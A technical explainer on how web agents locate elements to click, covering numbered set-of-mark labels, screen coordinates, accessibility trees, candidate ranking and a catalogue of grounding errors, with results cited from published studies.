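# How web agents find the element to click: numbered labels, screen coordinates and grounding errors

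## From an intended action to a click

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find a one-way flight from Boston to Denver on 12 June". *WebUncertainty* (2026) describes such agents as autonomous systems that perceive a page through its underlying structure or through screenshots, make decisions and execute them. Choosing the next action is called planning. The agent must then identify one particular element (a button, a link, a text field) or one point on the screen to act on, because a browser cannot click on the phrase "the search button". This step is called grounding.

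### One turn of the loop

A web agent works in turns. It observes the page and chooses an action, the browser performs the action, and the agent observes the page again. Most web agents repeat this cycle until the task is complete, according to *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026). Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write one turn as a formula:

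aₜ = π(sₜ, T, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})

Here T is the task, sₜ is what the agent observes at turn t, and the braces hold the actions it has taken so far. The model π maps these to the next action, aₜ. The website then changes, and the agent observes its new state on the next turn. The agent's only memory in this formula is its list of past actions, so if it clicks the wrong button, it can detect the mistake only from the next observation.

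An ordinary program sits between the model and the browser. It prepares the observation, reads the model's answer and passes the action to the browser. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, this program accepts exactly one action per turn and checks that the browser can perform it. If the agent tries to click an element that does not exist, its next observation includes an error message. Clicking an existing but wrong element produces no error, because the action is valid.

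An imaginary airline page has a site-search box in its header, with a button marked "Search" beside it. The flight form further down has two city fields, a date field and its own "Search" button. Clicking the date field opens a calendar that shows June and July side by side, so the page then has two squares marked "12" as well as two "Search" buttons. An agent that has already typed in Boston and Denver needs three more turns. It clicks the date field, then 12 June, which closes the calendar, and then the flight form's "Search" button, which loads the results.

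### What the agent observes

*BeSafe-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, gives its web agents three views of each page: the raw HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree.

Developers write a page in HTML. According to *Document Object Model (DOM)* on MDN, a reference work for web developers, the browser parses this code into a tree called the DOM, which it keeps in memory and uses to display the page. Each element has a place in the tree. On the airline page, one Search button is in the header and the other is in the flight form, so the agent can tell them apart if it receives enough of the tree to see where each one is.

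The browser then derives the accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers and similar tools. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry can have a name, a description, a role and a state. The role is the kind of element, such as a button or a list, and the state records things like whether a box is checked. The tree is much shorter than the full DOM and keeps most of the information an agent needs. But both Search buttons may well appear as role "button", name "Search", and both calendar squares as "12".

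A screenshot uses far fewer tokens (the units in which a language model reads text) than raw HTML. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a page with 423 HTML elements, whose code would take 186,490 tokens, compared with 1,445 for the image. A screenshot also shows the layout, for example that one Search button is at the top and the other is next to the date field. But it doesn't include a list of the elements that respond to a click.

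Designers disagree somewhat about how much to trust accessibility trees. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that agents should use screenshots alone because the trees depend on developers' voluntary labelling and are widely incomplete or wrong. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that also covers desktop and mobile software, supports screenshots, trees or both. Its main results use screenshots alone because they are available everywhere and clean structural data is not.

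### The three parts of an action

Zheng and colleagues define an action as a triplet (e, o, v) of the element e, the operation o to perform on it, and a value v if the operation needs one. Typing the departure city is (departure field, Type, "Boston"). Pressing the flight form's button is (flight Search button, Click, no value). Most of what people do on websites fits this form, but dragging doesn't fit well because a drag has both a start and an end. Dragging is also rare in the data used to build and test agents. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) labelled 15,700 tasks from four web datasets by the interactions they require, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. On their own benchmark, ten open-weight agents passed an average of 12.4% of drag-and-gesture items, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest family of skills.

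A model usually produces the triplet indirectly. In the agent that Zheng and colleagues built, the model first describes the action it intends, such as "click the Search button in the flight form", and a further step converts the description into something the browser can execute. They found that simple text processing recovers the operation and the value reasonably well. Identifying the element is harder because the description is only a phrase, while the browser needs a specific DOM node or screen position.

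This is where the line between planning and grounding runs. In the airline example, planning covers the decision that the date is filled in and the flight search should now start. Grounding covers getting from "the Search button in the flight form" to that button and not the one in the header. (*WebUncertainty* uses "planning" more narrowly, for breaking an instruction into subgoals. The wider sense, deciding on the next action, is the one that contrasts with grounding.)

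Some agents split the two jobs between models. In the design of Gou and colleagues, a general model looks at the screenshot and writes the description, and a separate model, trained only for grounding, takes the description and the screenshot and returns a point. Their training data covers three ways in which people refer to an element: by its looks ("the blue button"), by its position ("the button under the date field") and by its function ("start the flight search"). Any of these could single out the right Search button, whereas a grounding model given only "Click Search" has to guess. Other agents output an action in one pass, without a description. The distinction still applies to them, but it is harder to observe.

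### The same click as a number and as a point

Both ways of naming a target depend on where elements are. An element's bounding box is the smallest rectangle that contains all of it, including padding and border, as MDN's *Element* defines it. The browser measures the box from the top left corner of the viewport, the part of the page currently visible. With the calendar open, a few entries from the airline page might look like this, in pixels:

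| Number | Element | Bounding box (x, y, width, height) | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | button "Search", in the header | 1130, 24, 90, 36 | (1175, 42) |
| 31 | button "Search", in the flight form | 980, 412, 120, 48 | (1040, 436) |
| 52 | "12", under June | 810, 460, 40, 40 | (830, 480) |
| 82 | "12", under July | 910, 500, 40, 40 | (930, 520) |

To press the flight form's button by number, the agent outputs something like click(31). The program between the model and the browser assigns these numbers. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office software, that program extracts the visible interactive elements from the DOM or the accessibility tree and gives each one an identifier, a text description and a bounding box. The agent answers with an identifier, and the program matches it to a place on the page. The numbers may appear in a text list, on the screenshot itself (a technique called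 set-of-mark), or both. In *WebRISE* (2026), which uses an agent to test web pages written by AI models, each number is valid for only one observation, and the program issues new ones after every action. After the airline's calendar closes, for example, 52 might belong to a link in the page footer.

The program now has an element and has to get it clicked. Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, is a fair example of how, since Zheng and colleagues used it to run their agents on live websites. Playwright's *Locator* gives the sequence: wait until the element passes a set of checks, scroll it into view if necessary, click its centre with the mouse, and wait for any new page that the click sets loading. For the flight form's button the centre is (980 + 120/2, 412 + 48/2), or (1040, 436). The checks, listed in Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, are that the request matches exactly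 one element and that this element

- is visible, with a bounding box that is not empty;
- is stable, with the same bounding box for at least two consecutive animation frames;
- is enabled;
- would itself receive the click, with nothing lying over it at that point.

Playwright's *Actions* explains that the library tries again if the page replaces the element during the checks. If the checks don't pass within a time limit (30 seconds by default), the click fails with an error.

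To press the same button by position, the agent outputs click(1040, 436). The program can pass those two numbers to the browser almost unchanged if the model and the browser use the same scale. According to React Native's copy of the browser's control protocol, Chrome accepts a mouse event with a type, such as "pressed" or "released", and x and y coordinates measured from the edges of the viewport. The event doesn't specify an element, so the browser finds what is at that point and sends the click to whatever is on top. MDN's *Document* describes a function that a script can use beforehand to find the topmost element at a given point. The function skips elements set to ignore the mouse and returns nothing if the point is outside the visible page.

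On a stable page, both commands produce a mouse click at (1040, 436). Their results differ when the page is not in the state the agent assumed. Suppose the calendar has failed to close and covers the flight form's button. With click(31), Playwright detects that another element would receive the click, waits, and eventually reports an error that the agent can read. With click(1040, 436), the click lands on the calendar's square for 1 July and changes the departure date without any error. Not every click on an element goes through these checks, because Playwright can also send a click event straight to an element whether or not it is visible. Builders should therefore know which behaviour a given tool has.

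None of the checks tests whether the element is the right one. The header's Search button is visible, stable, enabled and uncovered, so click(7) will run without an error even if it is the wrong button.

### Why web pages make this hard

Much of the evidence on grounding comes from one dataset, *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites in 31 domains, such as travel and shopping. Crowd workers proposed the tasks and then demonstrated them. At each step they selected an element and then chose the operation to perform on it, while a tool saved a snapshot of every page. The average task takes 7.3 actions. At each step, the agent being tested receives the task, the current page and the previous actions, and must predict the next element and operation. The dataset has separate test sets for new tasks on familiar websites, for unfamiliar websites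 and for unfamiliar domains.

The average page in this collection has 1,135 elements. Deng and colleagues cut that to 580 by keeping only elements that are visible and carry some meaning. Their filter kept 94.7% of the correct targets in the training data, so it removed the right answer from about one step in twenty before any model processed the page. Zheng and colleagues later paired the pages with screenshots and cleaned them again, and their three test sets average 494, 607 and 612 elements per page. On each page, the worker clicked one of these elements, though occasionally several would have worked equally well.

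Web pages have grown since the Mind2Web data was collected. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) reports that the accessibility organisation WebAIM surveyed the home pages of the top million websites in February 2026 and found an average of 1,437 elements, 22.5% more than a year earlier. That count is unfiltered, so it should be compared with Mind2Web's unfiltered figure of 1,135 rather than its filtered figure of 580. Even then, the samples differ, and WebAIM's covers only home pages.

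Many elements have no text, or have their text in a neighbouring element, as Zheng and colleagues point out. A magnifying-glass icon may be a button with no name, and the words "Departure date" may appear beside a field without being linked to it in the code. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* cites WebAIM's finding that 46.3% of home pages had at least one empty link, 30.6% had an empty button and 51% had a form field without a label. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree may find no text for such an element to match against its description of the intended target.

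Other elements have the same text as one another. A page of search results can repeat "Add to cart" thirty times, and the open calendar on the airline page shows nearly every number from 1 to 31 twice. The agent must then use position or structure to find the right one. The calendar's squares are also small, so a click 25 pixels to the left of the centre of 12 June selects 11 June.

### Right action, right element

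Suppose the agent on the airline page outputs click(7), and the header's site-wide search runs instead of the flight search. The agent may have meant to press that button because it misjudged what that search is for, or it may have meant to press the flight form's button but picked the wrong number. The click and the failure are the same either way, but the remedies differ. The first mistake calls for better reasoning about the task, and the second calls for a better way of connecting a description to an element.

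An evaluator therefore has to check whether the agent chose the right action at each step and whether it reached the element it meant. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) recommends evaluating planning and execution separately for much this reason, and *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) includes a measure that compares the step an agent planned with the action it performed. This comparison requires a record of the plan. An evaluator can see the grounding error if the agent wrote "click the Search button in the flight form" before it output 7, but has to infer the intended element if the agent output only the number.

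## Numbering the elements on a page

An agent can answer click(31) only if a program has already numbered the elements on the page. The program finds the elements that respond to clicks, drops the hidden ones, often cuts the rest to a few dozen, then numbers those that remain and shows the numbers to the model. Mistakes in the early stages matter most, because the model can only choose from the elements it receives.

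### From photographs to web pages

The practice of drawing numbers on the image itself comes from *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, could describe a photograph well but was poor at giving accurate coordinates for objects in it. Yang and colleagues used segmentation models to divide each image into regions, such as objects, and printed a number on each region. GPT-4V could then answer that the lamp was 12, and a program could use that number to look up the lamp's exact outline. Numbers work well as labels because a language model can write them in its answer, unlike marks such as red circles.

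If every number sits at the centre of its region, the numbers for a large region and a smaller one inside it can overlap. To prevent this, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues goes through the regions from smallest to largest. It removes from each region whatever the smaller ones already cover, then puts the number at the point farthest from the edges of what is left. If a region is so small that the number would hide it, the number goes just outside. On the airline page, the algorithm would put the calendar's number in its margin rather than on top of a date.

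Yang and colleagues tested the method on photographs and video, with at most 100 images per dataset, which they entered by hand into ChatGPT. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied it to live websites. Its agent needs no segmentation model, because the browser records where each element is. A rule-based script identifies interactive elements by type, draws a box around each one and prints a number in the box's top left corner. He and colleagues made all the boxes black after finding that using several colours lowered the success rate. The model also receives a text list with each element's type, its text and sometimes its aria-label, a name that developers attach for screen readers.

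WebVoyager completed 59.1% of 643 tasks on 15 websites, compared with 40.1% for a version that received only the accessibility tree. The second version had no screenshot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the numbered labels.

### Finding the interactive elements

A page script like WebVoyager's is easy to write and runs quickly. But it looks for expected element types, such as links, buttons and text fields, so it can miss a calendar square that a developer built from a plain box with some code attached.

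In *From Grounding to Planning*, Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) wrote a broader set of DOM rules using CSS selectors, the patterns web developers use to pick out elements. The rules cover links, buttons, table rows, tab bars, dialogs, checkboxes and several kinds of text field. They also add text from an element's attributes and related elements nearby, so a date field with no name could pick up the words "Departure date" from beside it. Rules like these need testing on real sites. For example, the link rule excludes links that contain an image, apparently to avoid adverts, so it would skip a product photo that opens the product's page unless another rule caught it.

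The browser has already done much of this work when it builds the accessibility tree. Playwright MCP, a version of Playwright that AI models can call as a tool, relies on this tree. Playwright's *Snapshots* says the tool gives a reference to every node, including headings and list items. It therefore doesn't have to decide which elements are interactive, but the list is longer, and any names the developers left out are missing from it too. Some tools combine the tree with other sources. Browserbase's *Evolving computer use with code* describes a page summary that uses both the accessibility tree and a pruned DOM.

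The remaining option is to number elements from the image, using a model that detects them or reads their text. This is the only way to number things that have no useful entry in the page's structure, such as shapes drawn on a canvas. Current tools tend not to number those. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends screen coordinates for canvas apps, maps and custom widgets without accessibility markup.

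Shlomov and colleagues compared these approaches on 777 steps from Mind2Web. They told the agent what to do and named the target, as in "Click Submit", so it only had to find the element. All the results below are for GPT-4o:

| How the agent found elements | Text only | With screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's page script | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Broader DOM rules | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Image analysis and text recognition | not tested | 70.2% |

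Changing the model made much less difference. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, scored 87.1% with the DOM rules and no screenshot, only 1.2 points below GPT-4o. Image analysis scored lowest, which Shlomov and colleagues attribute to text recognition that misses some elements and has no access to elements' roles or hidden names.

The 12-point gap between the script and the rules probably overstates the difference between the two detectors. The pipelines also differed in their prompts and in the text they attached to each element. More importantly, Shlomov and colleagues kept 6,362 steps after discarding 823 on which their own rules failed to find the target, about 11% of the steps they could check. Counting the discarded steps as failures would lower the rules' score from 90.4% to roughly 80%. WebVoyager's script might also have failed on many of those steps, but the researchers didn't run it on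 them.

They also removed 218 of the 995 sampled steps because the page contained a duplicate of the target, as when a button and a link both read "Jobs".

### Dropping hidden and nested elements

The DOM holds many elements that the user can't see. The airline's calendar stays closed until the user clicks the date field, but its 61 day squares may already be in the tree. Numbering them would lengthen the list and could lead the agent to try clicks that can't succeed.

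Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a set of browser tools that its Claude models can call, defines three settings for how much of a page to return. The default returns every visible element, "interactive" returns only those a user can operate, and "all" adds elements outside the viewport. Limiting the list to the viewport keeps it short, but a flight form further down the page gets no number until the agent scrolls to it.

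Elements can also cover others that the browser drew earlier. By default, the open-source agent Browser Use filters elements by this drawing order, called paint order. If the calendar fails to close and covers the flight form's Search button, such a filter can drop the button from the list, giving the agent a chance to notice the problem before it clicks.

A program also needs a rule for numbering nested elements. A button often contains an icon and text, and the program could number all three although they do the same thing. Dropping the inner elements usually helps, but it causes problems when one has its own function, like a small "remove" cross inside a clickable flight card. Shlomov and colleagues found nested targets in Mind2Web where the dataset marks a text field as correct for "Click on Search", although a search button inside the same box fits the instruction better.

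### Shortening the list

Several hundred elements can remain even after this filtering. A long list uses more tokens and makes it harder to choose the right element. Shlomov and colleagues found that accuracy fell as lists grew, even when they made sure the target was included. Many agents therefore rank the elements and keep only the top 20 to 70.

The usual measure of this step is candidate recall, the share of lists that contain the target. For lists of k elements,

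recall(k) = (steps whose k-element list contains the target) / (all steps)

and therefore

element accuracy = recall(k) × (accuracy on the lists that contain the target).

If recall is 54%, even a model that never makes a mistake scores only 54%. The model reads the whole list, so it can still choose a target that is ranked too low. If the target is missing, the model can only pick a wrong element or, if the design allows, answer "none of these". The agent then needs a new list, because neither a stronger model nor more reasoning can fix the problem.

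Misses also add up over a task. An average Mind2Web task takes about seven actions. If recall is 80% at each action and the misses are independent (a simplification), all seven lists contain their targets in only 21% of tasks. At 96% recall, that rises to 75%.

A common way to rank is by meaning. A sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, encodes the task and the text of every element, and the program sorts the elements by how close their vectors are to the task's. Shlomov and colleagues measured recall for this method and for two corrections to it:

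| Ranking | 20 elements | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 54% | 64% | 74% | 80% |
| Meaning and text length | 62% | 69% | 80% | 85% |
| Meaning and position | 72% | 80% | 93% | 95% |
| Meaning, length and position | 73% | 83% | 92% | 96% |

The length correction is needed because the encoder seems to favour elements whose text is about as long as the task description. A task description is usually at least a sentence long, but 92% of the targets in the training data have fewer than six words. Shlomov and colleagues therefore sorted the elements into three groups by length and drew from each in proportion to how often targets of that length occur. To correct for position, they took 92% of the list from the top 700 pixels of the page, where most targets are.

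Position accounted for most of the result, which calls for caution because it reflects where people clicked in Mind2Web. The targets may be elsewhere on the page for an agent that mostly fills in long forms or pages through search results. Builders can easily measure recall on their own sites, since this requires only a set of steps with known targets and no calls to the main model.

Shortening the list of elements can make the agent less accurate if the ranking is poor. When the agent had to work out the next step for itself, it chose the right element 47.4% of the time from the full list. With 30 elements ranked by meaning alone, this fell to 40.1%. With 30 ranked by all three signals, it rose to 49.1%, the best result at any list length tested.

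### Elements without readable text

All these rankings depend on the element having some text. To test how far this dependence goes, Chen and Jacucci (2026), in *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding*, compared five sentence encoders with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to those that are rare among the candidates. BM25 does not account for meaning, so it treats "preferences" and "settings" as different words.

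On 5,941 Mind2Web steps, with a median of 410 candidates each, no encoder was significantly better than BM25 at ranking the target first. BM25 ranked the target in the top ten 19.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best encoder. These figures are low partly because the query was the whole task plus the actions so far. In two collections of phone tasks, BM25 ranked the target first 55.7% of the time when the query described the single step, but only 22.4% when it gave the overall goal. Chen and Jacucci attribute the difference to the query, though the two collections also differ in other ways. If an agent writes its intended action before it receives the list, that description is probably a better query than the user's request.

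They call the extent to which plain word matching predicts an encoder's successes "lexical coupling". They built a predictor from two word-matching ranks, along with the number of candidates and the kind of label the target has. Given one step where the encoder succeeded and one where it failed, the predictor rated the successful step as more likely to succeed 82% to 88% of the time. In a more direct test on 3,000 phone steps, they blanked only the target's visible text and description. The share of steps where BM25 ranked the target first fell from 50.8% to 12.5%, and the encoders' shares fell by between 22 and 32 points.

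Icons are therefore hard to rank. For the 474 Mind2Web targets with no readable text, no method ranked the target first more than 0.5% of the time. One phone example is an overflow icon, the three dots that open a menu, next to a media item. Its only text is a generic identifier from the app's code. BM25 ranked it 85th and two of the encoders ranked it 54th and 102nd, so all three would have left it off a list of 50. Training an encoder on the phone data raised its overall score from 51.8% to 69.4%, but the trained encoder scored only 15.1% when the target's text was blanked.

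Chen and Jacucci suggest ranking elements by word match first, then reordering them with a model that uses meaning or images. The first stage has to be lenient with icons, because reordering can't restore an element that the word match has removed. A simple precaution is to keep every visible element without text, whatever its rank. The model can then recognise the magnifying glass or the three dots by sight on a numbered screenshot.

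### Showing the numbers

The program can show its numbers in text, on the screenshot or both. Playwright MCP uses text by default and keeps the nesting of the accessibility tree. In its format, part of the airline page might read:

```
- banner:
  - textbox "Search this site" [ref=e6]
  - button "Search" [ref=e7]
- form "Flights":
  - textbox "Departure date" [ref=e30]
  - button "Search" [ref=e31]
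```

Unlike a flat list, the indentation shows which Search button belongs to the flight form. Playwright MCP can also add each element's bounding box to the text, which helps when the layout matters and the model receives no image.

Anthropic notes that reading the accessibility tree of a typical page also often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. Long pages remain a problem, so Anthropic tells developers to cap the output at 50,000 characters and to say in the text that it was cut, so that the model can ask for one part of the page.

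Numbered labels on a screenshot show the layout directly but take up space on the page. The airline's calendar squares are 40 pixels wide and already contain numbers, so the label 52 appears next to the date 12. Yang and colleagues advised against numeric marks on images full of numbers. Letters or a distinct style of label would be safer on a calendar.

In the detector comparison by Shlomov and colleagues, adding the screenshot improved results by only 0.8 points with WebVoyager's script and 2.1 points with the DOM rules when the agent had already been told what to look for. The gain was nearly seven points when the agent also had to decide what to do next.

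### From the answer back to the element

WebVoyager's model writes a short thought, then an action containing a number. The click tool in the Python library takes an element's index, according to Browser Use's *Available Tools*. Playwright MCP takes a reference such as e31, and Anthropic's tools take one such as ref_31. The prefix makes a reference harder to confuse with a price or a date.

The program then looks up the reference in a table it made when it read the page. Anthropic lets the developer choose what to store in this table, which may be the node's accessibility tree identifier or a selector that finds the element again. An identifier points to exactly one node but stops working if the page rebuilds that part. A selector can still work after the rebuild, though it may match a different element.

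References also expire. Playwright MCP's references are valid until the page changes, and most of its tools return a fresh snapshot after each action. A click on an expired reference fails with a suggestion to take a new snapshot. Anthropic's references last until the tab loads another page or its DOM changes substantially. The developer must not renumber elements before then, because a click on a reassigned reference would raise no error.

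This matters more when the model issues several actions at once, which Anthropic's tools allow. Claude may click a search box, type a query and press Enter after reading the page only once. The developer's program runs the actions in order, stops at the first failure and reports the rest as not executed, because Claude planned each action assuming the earlier ones would work.

Once the lookup succeeds, the program dispatches the click, with whatever checks the browser library provides.

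### Searching the page instead of listing it

Current tools also let the model search for specific elements. Playwright MCP has a text search that returns the matching nodes, their references and a few lines of context. The command-line version works the same way. In the example from Playwright's *Interaction*, a search for "Add to cart" returns one button, e42, which the agent then clicks. Anthropic's equivalent accepts a description such as "search field" and returns up to 20 matches.

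Missing the target is less serious with search, because the model can try again in other words. But repeated searches can still miss it. A page with thirty "Add to cart" buttons has more matches than Anthropic's limit allows, and a text search can't find an icon that has no text.

Some developers now want to drop numbered lists. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Browser Use co-founder Zunic writes that the tool's first version contained thousands of lines of code for extracting and indexing elements. Zunic now thinks such code constrains models that have already learned how browsers work. The newer design lets the model write Python that controls Chrome directly. Microsoft similarly argues that an interface that accepts one action at a time limits models that are good at writing code.

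Zunic supports this with examples rather than success rates. In one, an agent wrote its own missing file-upload function in the middle of a task. The code must still identify an element, either with a selector, which can have the same problems with duplicates and missing names, or with coordinates, which Zunic's agent used on a Microsoft Azure page made of nested frames.

Both designs are currently in use, even within one company. Browser Use's command-line tool has replaced its click command with Python, while its library still numbers elements. The library can also carry out all 31 actions in Anthropic's toolset, including clicks by reference.

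## Errors when the agent picks a number

An agent that answers with a number can go wrong in seven main ways. A developer can usually tell them apart if the log records, for each turn, the model's description of the element it meant to choose, the list of numbered elements, the labelled screenshot and the number chosen. The examples in the table use the airline page with its calendar open. The flight form's Search button is 31, the header's Search button is 7, and the calendar square for 12 June is 52.

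| Error | Example | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Target absent | The program cut the list and dropped the flight form's Search button | No entry fits the description |
| Invented label | The agent gives a number to a button that has none | A "not found" error, or a number that belongs to an unrelated element |
| Neighbour's label | The agent intends 12 June and answers 53 | The number belongs to the element beside the one described |
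| Page content read as a label | The agent intends 12 June and answers 12 | The number is printed on the target itself |
| Covered label | The label 51 lies over the label 52 | The label is illegible on the saved screenshot |
| Out-of-date number | The agent answers 52 after the calendar has closed | The number fits the description in an earlier list only |
| Forced choice | Nothing in the list is useful, and the agent clicks 7 | A valid click that does nothing for the task |

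### Targets without a label

Models often supply a number even when the list lacks the target and they should decline to choose. Zheng and colleagues found this while studying label errors in their agent, SeeAct. GPT-4V first described the next action from a plain screenshot. It then received the page again with a red box around each candidate and a white number at the box's bottom left corner. Its instructions were to check that the target had a box and a number, and to answer "NA" if it didn't.

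Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 100 steps in which the description was right but the chosen element was wrong. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label, and GPT-4V made up a label. In one case, it gave the number 12 to an element that wasn't among the candidates. In another, it used a 5 printed nearby as the label.

These are shares of errors, so they don't show how often GPT-4V invented a label overall. SeeAct's design also gave it many opportunities to invent one. The program presented the 50 top-ranked elements in groups of 17, so at least two of the three groups normally lacked the target, and the right answer for each of those was "NA".

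If the agent invents a number that isn't in the list, the lookup fails and the program can report the error. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) counted such failures on WorkArena, a benchmark of 330 office tasks. The agents chose elements by identifier from either the accessibility tree (about 6,700 tokens per step) or the HTML (about 56,700). The small open model gpt-oss-20b chose far more nonexistent elements with the HTML than with the accessibility tree, while gpt-5.1 hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose many more with the HTML when its thinking budget was 128 tokens, but not when it was 16,384.

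Weaker models seem to invent fewer numbers when the page is shorter and they think more. But shortening the page can make a stronger model complete fewer tasks. At its high reasoning setting, gpt-5.1 completed 73.3% of the tasks with HTML and 55.8% with the shorter accessibility tree.

Some targets have no label because they never appear in the screenshot. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based agent that had trouble with standard dropdown lists, whose options the browser draws outside the page. In one task the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. Han added a separate action that selects an option by its text. If the text matches nothing, the program returns the available options, which the model has no other way to see. An agent that relies on numbered screenshots needs a similar action.

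### The neighbour's label

In the other 46% of the sampled errors, GPT-4V found the right box but linked it to the wrong label. For example, it answered 10 for an element labelled 11, and 7 for one labelled 6. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the dense layout of web pages and the model's weak grasp of relative position.

Models newer than GPT-4V make a similar mistake on other kinds of image. *TerraArt* (2026) tested how models read maps and charts, and found that many tend to use the nearest label even when it belongs to something else. When the nearest label was misleading, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.59 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 0.82 to 0.21 for its GPT-6 Luna. A magnified crop of the image brought Sol back to 0.99 but didn't fix the problem for Luna. The crop also removed some of the surrounding lines, which may be what helped. Web pages could well be easier, since a box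 drawn around each element shows more clearly what its label belongs to.

The usual remedy is to give the model each element's text along with its number. Hongliang He and colleagues found that this reduced confusion between adjacent elements to some extent. Zheng and colleagues instead replaced the drawn labels with a list of lettered choices, each containing an element's HTML text. The share of steps with the right element and operation rose from 20.3% to 39.1% on a sample of 30 new tasks from familiar websites.

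When two entries in a text list read the same, the model can pick the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues show a page with three identical "Schedule" buttons and report that the model tends to choose the first. On the airline page, the first "Search" in the list is the wrong one because it belongs to the header.

*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a version of SeeAct rebuilt to find out where it fails. Röder and colleagues classified the errors from one run with Gemini 1.5 Pro by hand and attributed 20.3% of them to elements that the agent couldn't tell apart. One page had several buttons with the text "booking", and nothing in the shortened HTML distinguished them. They recommend adding text from the surrounding elements, which on the airline page would show that one Search button is beside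 a date field.

### Dates read as labels

The WebVoyager paper (He et al.) reports that the agent sometimes mistook a date on a calendar for a label. On the airline page, an agent making this mistake would answer 12 to choose 12 June, and the program would click whatever element is labeled 12, perhaps a link in the menu.

This error is part of a wider analysis of why WebVoyager fails, in which He and colleagues sampled 300 tasks and assigned a main reason to each failed one. Visual grounding problems were the main reason for 24.8% of the failures, behind the 44.4% in which the agent got stuck and ran out of steps. WebVoyager failed about 41% of its tasks, so visual grounding was the main problem in roughly one task in ten.

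That figure is only a rough guide to label errors. The category also includes misread phonetic symbols and formulas, and page changes the agent didn't notice. It leaves out typing into the wrong text box, which He and colleagues count as hallucination, although a wrong label could also cause it.

In one example from He and colleagues, the agent searched Google Flights for a one-way flight from New York to London on 22 January. It selected 22 December, then tried and failed to correct the date a few steps later. They say its target date was 22 January throughout, but it couldn't select the right label.

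Letter labels would avoid the clash with dates, but they seem harder to use in general. When Zheng and colleagues compared label styles in the bottom left position, GPT-4V chose the right element 27.0% of the time with numbers, 19.4% with single letters and 19.8% with pairs of letters. A compromise could be to keep numbers but start them at 200 on any page with a calendar, so that an answer of 12 would match no element and raise an error.

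### Crowded and covered labels

Labels also fail when the model can't see them properly. Röder and colleagues drew red boxes on screenshots around the elements that a ranking model had selected. They reported that the ranking model sometimes selected several nested elements, such as a container and the items inside it, and that their overlapping boxes hid the content of neighbouring elements. Other boxes belonged to invisible elements, such as the options of a closed dropdown list, so they appeared to mark whatever else was there.

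Röder and colleagues chose settings that exaggerate the overlap in their illustration, and say the effect is usually milder. In preliminary tests, merging neighbouring boxes seemed to help. The program also has the position of every label it draws, so it can detect overlaps and move or drop the colliding labels before it sends the screenshot.

Even when the label is clear and the number is right, the click can fail because another element covers the target. Enomoto and colleagues found that every model they compared had fewer of these blocked clicks when it read HTML instead of the accessibility tree. The HTML included the z-index, a style value that controls which elements lie on top, and the researchers suspect that the stronger models used it to work out what was covered.

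### Numbers that have expired

When a program renumbers the elements after every action, the old numbers often remain in the model's input. WebVoyager keeps every thought and action but only the three most recent observations, so "Click [52]" can remain in the input long after the screenshot showing which element was number 52 has been removed.

*GEPA-Curator* (2026), a method for automatically improving agents' prompts, revised the prompt of an agent for WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. The existing prompt already required the agent to confirm that its chosen identifier was in the latest HTML, but an old number can still be there and belong to a different element. The revised version added "Element IDs change on every step!" and a ban on reusing identifiers from earlier reasoning.

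An agent that picks a number from an earlier turn may or may not get an error, depending on how the program assigns numbers. If the program restarts from 1 on every turn, the old number will usually match some element on the current page, and the program will click it. If the program never reuses a number during a task, the old number won't match anything and the program can return an error, as Playwright's tool does for expired references.

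*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends returning this kind of specific error message with a fresh snapshot of the page. Its system prompt also includes a rule that the agent must never retry a failed action and must try a fundamentally different approach. That rule is too broad for expired references, because the agent should usually click the same button again using its new number.

Temporary numbers aren't reliable for saving an agent's actions and running them again later. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which records actions on web apps for replay, uses numbers while the agent is working but saves a selector based on properties such as the element's role, name and visible text. If the selector doesn't match exactly one element, the program refuses the action, which loses the agent a turn but keeps ambiguous clicks out of the recording. On the airline page, it would refuse a click on either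 Search button unless something besides their text set them apart.

### Valid numbers that are wrong

Most of these errors can produce a number in the current list. When that happens, the click raises no error, because the program doesn't check whether the agent meant that element.

An experiment in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* shows how much this can mislead an evaluator. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano used the same basic actions (click, type, select and hover) in two formats. In the first, the model wrote out the action and its target. In the second, it chose from a numbered list of the actions possible on the current page, so each number specified both the operation and the element. Invalid actions fell from 34% in the first format to 2% in the second.

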